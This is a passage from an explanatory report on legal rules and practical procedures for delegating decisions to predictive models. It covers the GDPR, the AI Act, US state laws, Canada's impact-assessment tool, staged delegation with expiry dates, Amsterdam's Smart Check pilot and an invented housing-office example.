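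Colorado can't fully enforce the law yet. In April 2026 the US Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the earlier act, and on April 27 the court approved an order that bars the state's attorney general from acting on violations that occur before a cutoff date. According to Legal 500, that date is 14 days after the court rules on the plaintiff's request for an injunction, which the plaintiff has 28 days to file after Colorado adopts its final regulations. If Colorado adopted the regulations on January 10, 2027, the plaintiff could file as late as February 7, and if the court then took two months to rule, the attorney general couldn't act on violations up to about April 21. Companies' duties still begin on January 1 because the order doesn't strike the law down.

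### Bans, human decisions and appeals

| Law | What triggers it | What counts as human involvement | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect, or a score that others rely on heavily | Real authority to change the result | Human intervention, a chance to respond and contest, and an explanation |
| AI Act, crime prediction | Predicting that someone will offend from profiling or personality alone | Approval by a person doesn't lift the ban | Nothing specific, since the use is illegal |
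| AI Act, high-risk systems | Use in a listed field, such as credit or hiring | Trained overseers who can disregard or stop the system | An explanation of the system's role |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers can define further | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest |
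| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces people in a significant decision | Understanding, analysis and authority to change the decision | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based solely or mainly on an automated system | Corroboration, with the same data or other information | A description of the data used |
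| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Meaningful review after an unfavorable decision | An explanation, correction of data, and a review if commercially reasonable |

Only the AI Act's rule on crime prediction forbids a use whoever makes the final decision. SB 947 requires a person to take part before the employer disciplines or dismisses someone. Article 22 also requires a person, except where a contract, a law or consent permits full automation, and under the contract and consent exceptions it falls back to a review on request. The ordinary UK rules and Colorado's law mostly offer a review afterwards, and California's privacy rules let most businesses do the same. (Canada's federal government varies its requirements with the likely impact of a decision.)

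Having a person decide beforehand, rather than on appeal, matters most to people who can't afford to wait. A driver who wins an appeal after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income. *Goldberg v. Kelly* addressed a similar problem for welfare recipients. An appeal also helps only those who know about it, and PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

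Institutions can satisfy a rule that requires human review in advance by using reviewers who approve almost everything. To prevent this, California's privacy rules and the Dutch authority's draft describe what the reviewer must be able to do. None of the laws in the table requires an institution to show that its reviewers improve the decisions, which many reviewers in the experiments failed to do.

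### No legal limit on how far ahead a model may predict

Whether these laws apply depends on the effect on a person, the field in which an institution uses the system, or the degree of automation, and none of them limits how far ahead a model may predict. If a lender automatically refuses a loan, Article 22 applies in the same way whether the score predicts default over six months or 20 years.

A few legal duties could indirectly restrict long forecasts. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state that level in the instructions. Colorado law requires developers to document intended uses and known limitations. If a developer had tested a model only on two-year outcomes, a regulator could reasonably ask why a lender was using it to judge a ten-year loan. But neither law tells developers to report accuracy separately for each horizon,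 so a model that predicts well at six months could be useless at six years without the documentation showing it.

Some laws limit how far back a decision-maker may look. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, credit bureaus generally can't report most negative information after seven years, or a bankruptcy after ten. No comparable rule stops a lender from using the information that remains to predict a borrower's next 30 years.

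## Procedures for choosing what to delegate

Where the law allows a model to make a decision, an institution still has to choose whether to delegate it. Published procedures for choosing range from a chart a manager could sketch in a minute to a questionnaire with 106 questions.

### Dhar's map

*When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) plots decision problems on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance today's best systems do. The vertical axis is how damaging each error is. A rising line, the "automation frontier", separates problems suitable for automation (below it) from those people should keep (above it). The line rises because a model must be more accurate when its errors do more damage.

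Dhar gives no formula for the line, but a company could draw it by limiting the average loss per decision, which is the error rate times the average cost of an error. If the limit is $1, the model must be right at least 90% of the time when each error costs $10, and at least 99% when each costs $100. A model that is right 95% of the time and whose errors cost $50 each loses an average of $2.50 per decision, so it lies above the line. Better data could move it below the line by raising its accuracy to 98.5%, which would cut the loss to $0.75. A quick appeal that reduced the average cost of an error to $15 would cut the loss to the same amount without improving the model.

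In 2016 Dhar placed high-frequency trading and online advertising below the line. He placed diabetes prediction above it because even the best systems made too many costly errors, though he thought genomic data might eventually move it below. The forecast horizon affects a problem's position on the map only by changing its predictability, as with investment, which Dhar notes becomes slightly more predictable as the horizon shortens. The map does not separately account for how long a decision is binding.

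It also compares the model with chance, although the institution's alternative is usually its own staff. Low predictability is therefore not a reason to prefer people. Dhar says that people investing for the long term typically do no better than chance.

A single figure for cost per error also doesn't show who bears the cost. Dhar suggests that laws limiting liability for driverless cars could help insurance markets develop and lower the cost of error. Such laws might reduce what a manufacturer pays for an accident without making a pedestrian's injuries any less serious. An institution that counts only its own costs could move a decision below the line by shifting the cost of errors to other people.

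### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal departments must follow a more formal procedure. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in decisions affecting people's rights or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

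The department completes a questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points and questions about the decision's effects for 52. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those 77 points may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage, determines the impact level.

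| Level | Score | Typical effects of the decision | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
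| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board |

The last three columns follow the directive's April 2023 text. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The government's earlier proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also required departments to record overrides and use them to find problems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says this rule still applies, though it cites the 2023 text. The current questionnaire page confirms only that human involvement increases with the level.

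One point can change a system's level, which under the 2023 rules could determine whether a person had to make the final decision. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. With 61 points for reducing risks, it stays there. With 62, the department passes the 80% mark and deducts 15%, and the score falls to 45%, or Level II.

The questionnaire also requires departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On risk questions, a department can therefore get a lower impact level by knowing less about its system.

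There is little evidence of compliance. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early *Globe and Mail* report that departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. They have published more since then, but the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half concerned systems used by the immigration department. That department may automate more than others, or others may publish less. The published assessments can't show which, because they leave out systems that should have been assessed but weren't. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutions' incentives. According to *SCITUS* (2026), older systems had until June 24, 2026, to comply with the amended directive, so there has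 been little time to see how it works.

### Twenty-seven questions for developers

Wang and colleagues turned their seven objections to predictive optimization into a rubric of 27 questions. According to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a post about the work, campaigners can use the questions to challenge systems, and developers can use them to check their own. The rubric is meant to shift the burden of proof from a system's critics to its developers.

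For example, Optum's ImpactPro tool selects patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Some sick people have low costs because they have poor access to care, so costs can be a bad measure of need. If the burden of proof were on the developer, Optum would have to show that costs were a good enough measure before a hospital used the tool, instead of patients having to show that they weren't.

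The rubric and the Canadian questionnaire therefore differ when nobody knows whether a tool harms a certain group. The questionnaire assigns the lowest risk, while Wang and colleagues would consider the tool unjustified until the developer found out. Their approach is safer when errors are severe and hard to reverse. But for a tool that only decides who gets a reminder letter, the effort of finding proof could outweigh the harm from errors.

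The rubric gives no total score, so an agency with good answers to 20 of the 27 questions can't tell whether it has passed. Wang and colleagues found that all seven objections applied to all eight systems they studied, although some of the evidence was partial. Developers therefore have no example of a system that passed. The questions are better for finding reasons to reject a system than for deciding how much authority to give it.

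### Widening a model's authority in stages

An institution can give a model authority in stages as evidence accumulates. The first stage can be *silent running*, in which the model scores real cases but the decision-makers don't see the scores.

| Stage | What the model does | What should permit the next step | What should reverse this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Scores cases without affecting them | Accurate results over a full forecast horizon, including in each important group | Poor calibration, or no gain over existing practice |
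| Advice | Shows staff a score | Better decisions by staff who see scores than by similar staff who don't | Staff copy wrong scores, or most of their overrides are mistakes |
| Decisions within limits | Decides routine cases up to a fixed number and value, and refers the rest | Fewer costly errors than staff make on similar cases | Too many bad outcomes, or errors concentrated in one group |
| Wider authority | Takes on new groups, places or actions, one at a time | A separate test for each addition | A failed test, an alarm or an expired authorization |

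During silent running, the model can't change the outcomes it predicts. The test of Epic's updated sepsis model lacked this advantage because hospitals were already acting on its alerts. But silent running doesn't solve the selective labels problem, because staff decisions still determine which outcomes the institution can observe.

Silent running also has to last longer than the forecast horizon. If a bank can't wait more than two years to test a model that forecasts two years ahead, it has to test it on old records split by date, and it should give the model less authority because that evidence is weaker.

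Having the model advise staff may be the wrong second step. The chest X-ray experiment suggested that dividing cases between people and a model can work better than showing people its predictions. An institution that gets a similar result could skip the advice stage and let the model decide a small set of easy cases. Good results at the advice stage aren't enough evidence that the model can decide alone, because staff may have been correcting its errors.

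An alarm reverses a step in delegation when the data show a problem, whereas an *expiry date* ends the model's authority unless somebody shows that the model still works. The difference matters most when outcomes arrive late or nobody collects them, because an alarm might then never go off, but the model's authority would still expire.

An institution can use its own records of how error changes with model age to set the date when an authorization expires, and choose an earlier date if it expects a new law or policy. The date should also leave enough time to collect the evidence for renewal. If a model predicts outcomes three years ahead but is authorized for one year, the first renewals will have to rely on partial results, which is a reason to keep the model's authority narrow.

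Letting a model's approval expire is realistic only if the institution can manage without the model. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers will probably renew a doubtful model because nobody is left to make the decisions. Canada's 2023 text requires departments with higher-impact systems to plan for the system being unavailable.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The Netherlands had a strong reason to be careful with welfare algorithms after one introduced in 2013 wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud, according to Wang and colleagues. Some parents ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

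In 2021, Amsterdam began working on Smart Check, a fairer system for screening welfare applications. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, a model trained on past cases used 15 pieces of data to pick out applications that were more likely to need investigation, and an employee then checked them. The model assessed current applications, not applicants' future behavior, so the project tested careful, staged delegation but not long-range prediction.

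The city tested its model, Smart Check, for bias before using it. Its register entry listed this analysis, which covered characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, as one of the pilot's advantages. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the early tests revealed bias and the city revised the model, but some biases remained in a live pilot, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the pilot showed Smart Check was still not fair and effective. The journalists had obtained several versions of the model and data on how it evaluated real applicants.

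Smart Check is evidence against relying on bias tests that use only past cases, because the revised model still failed on new applicants. It also shows that a trial can lead an institution to give up a system even after spending a great deal of time and money on it. Before it had the results, Amsterdam wrote that it would decide at the end of the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, and it then dropped the system.

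The pilot processed live applications, so real applicants bore the risk of the model's errors. Running the model silently first could have shown whether it flagged women more often, before any flag led to an investigation. It couldn't have fully shown which flags were wrong, because the city finds most errors in an application by investigating it. To measure the model's errors, the city would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications, which would burden people it had no reason to suspect.

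### An invented housing office

The following office and all its numbers are invented. A public housing office has 10,000 tenants and wants to predict who will owe at least two months' rent. It has one model that predicts three months ahead and another that predicts three years ahead. It could use either to offer tenants help or to start evicting them. Tests on past tenants give these results:

| | Three months ahead | Three years ahead |
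|---|---|---|
| Tenants who will be in arrears | 400 | 1,000 |
| Among the 500 with the highest scores | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Among the other 9,500 | 200 (2.1%) | 900 (9.5%) |

The office helps tenants by having an adviser call them, at $50 a call. It estimates that a call prevents a quarter of the arrears expected within three months, and that each case prevented saves $2,000. A call to a tenant who is heading for arrears therefore saves $500 on average. By the usual cost formula, calling is worthwhile if a tenant's risk of arrears is above 10%. Calling the 500 tenants with the highest three-month scores would cost $25,000 and save $100,000. Calling everyone else would cost $475,000 and save another $100,000, so the office should stop at 500.

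The three-month horizon is long enough for this use. An adviser can call within two weeks, and a typical payment plan lasts two months.

The three-year list is less useful for offering help, both because it is less accurate and because advice about this winter's bills may do little for a tenant who loses her job in two years. If a call saved only $100 for each tenant heading for arrears in three years, 500 calls would cost $25,000 and save $10,000. But the office could use the predicted total of 1,000 to plan how many advisers it will need. It doesn't need to know which tenants will be in trouble to do this, and it can revise the plan every year. The total could still be badly wrong if a recession hit many tenants at once.

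Eviction requires much stronger evidence. It takes six months in this example, so a three-month forecast ends before the tenant has left, and she may suffer the effects for years. The three-year forecast covers more of that period, but 400 of the 500 tenants on its list would not be in arrears. If the office considers a needless eviction nine times as bad as failing to evict someone who will fall into arrears, it needs a risk above 90% to justify evicting. The average risk is well below that on both lists, at 40% for the three-month forecast and 20% for the three-year forecast.

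Even if a much better model passed the 90% threshold, the office would still have a reason not to use it, because a tenant with a high score may owe nothing today. She can't pay off a debt that doesn't exist yet, and once the office evicts her, nobody can find out whether she would have paid. The office therefore decides to start evictions only over actual arrears, after an officer has heard the tenant's side. Someone who cared only about average losses could reject this rule, because it depends on a view about the office's obligations to its tenants.

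| | Offering help | Planning the number of advisers | Eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Three months | Three years, for totals only | No forecast |
| Scope | Up to 500 calls a quarter, to tenants with at least a year of payment records | The whole office, with no list of names | Neither model may be used |
| Referral | An adviser assesses tenants with shorter records | A manager reviews every forecast | An officer handles every case |
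| Reserved for people | The terms of any payment plan | The budget | Whether to start proceedings, and every later step |
| Review date | Authority expires after 12 months | Authority expires with each annual budget | A new assessment before anyone proposes using a score |

For offers of help, staff may add tenants to the list but not remove them. A tenant who tells a caretaker that she lost her job yesterday should get a call whatever her score, and so should anyone who asks for one. An unnecessary call does little harm, so an officer doesn't need to approve each name. Letting staff add tenants also helps the office reach some of the 200 whom the model misses.

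Before making any calls, the office scores tenants with the three-month model every month for three months, then waits three more months for the last results. If the model still ranks tenants well, the office calls 250 tenants chosen at random from the 500 with the highest scores. Suppose 75 of the tenants it calls fall into arrears, compared with 100 of the 250 it doesn't call. If the calls had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 50.

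The calls then have a performative effect, meaning they change the outcome the model predicts. Tenants with a predicted risk of 40% now fall into arrears only 30% of the time, so a model retrained on their records would underestimate their risk without a call. The office could avoid this by leaving a small random group without calls, but that is hard to justify once it knows that calls work. It could instead record who got a call and predict the risk without one, using data on tenants from the original trial. Those data will become outdated, which is one reason for the 12-month limit.

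The greatest danger is that the office will later use the help list for evictions, much as Wisconsin courts began using COMPAS scores in sentencing. Canada's directive would require the department to update its assessment after such a change of scope. On Dhar's map, the score would be as predictable as before, but an error would do far more harm. The office should also store the scores where eviction officers can't open them. An officer who knew a tenant had been on the list might be less willing to give her another week to pay, and tenants who suspected this would have good reason to refuse help.
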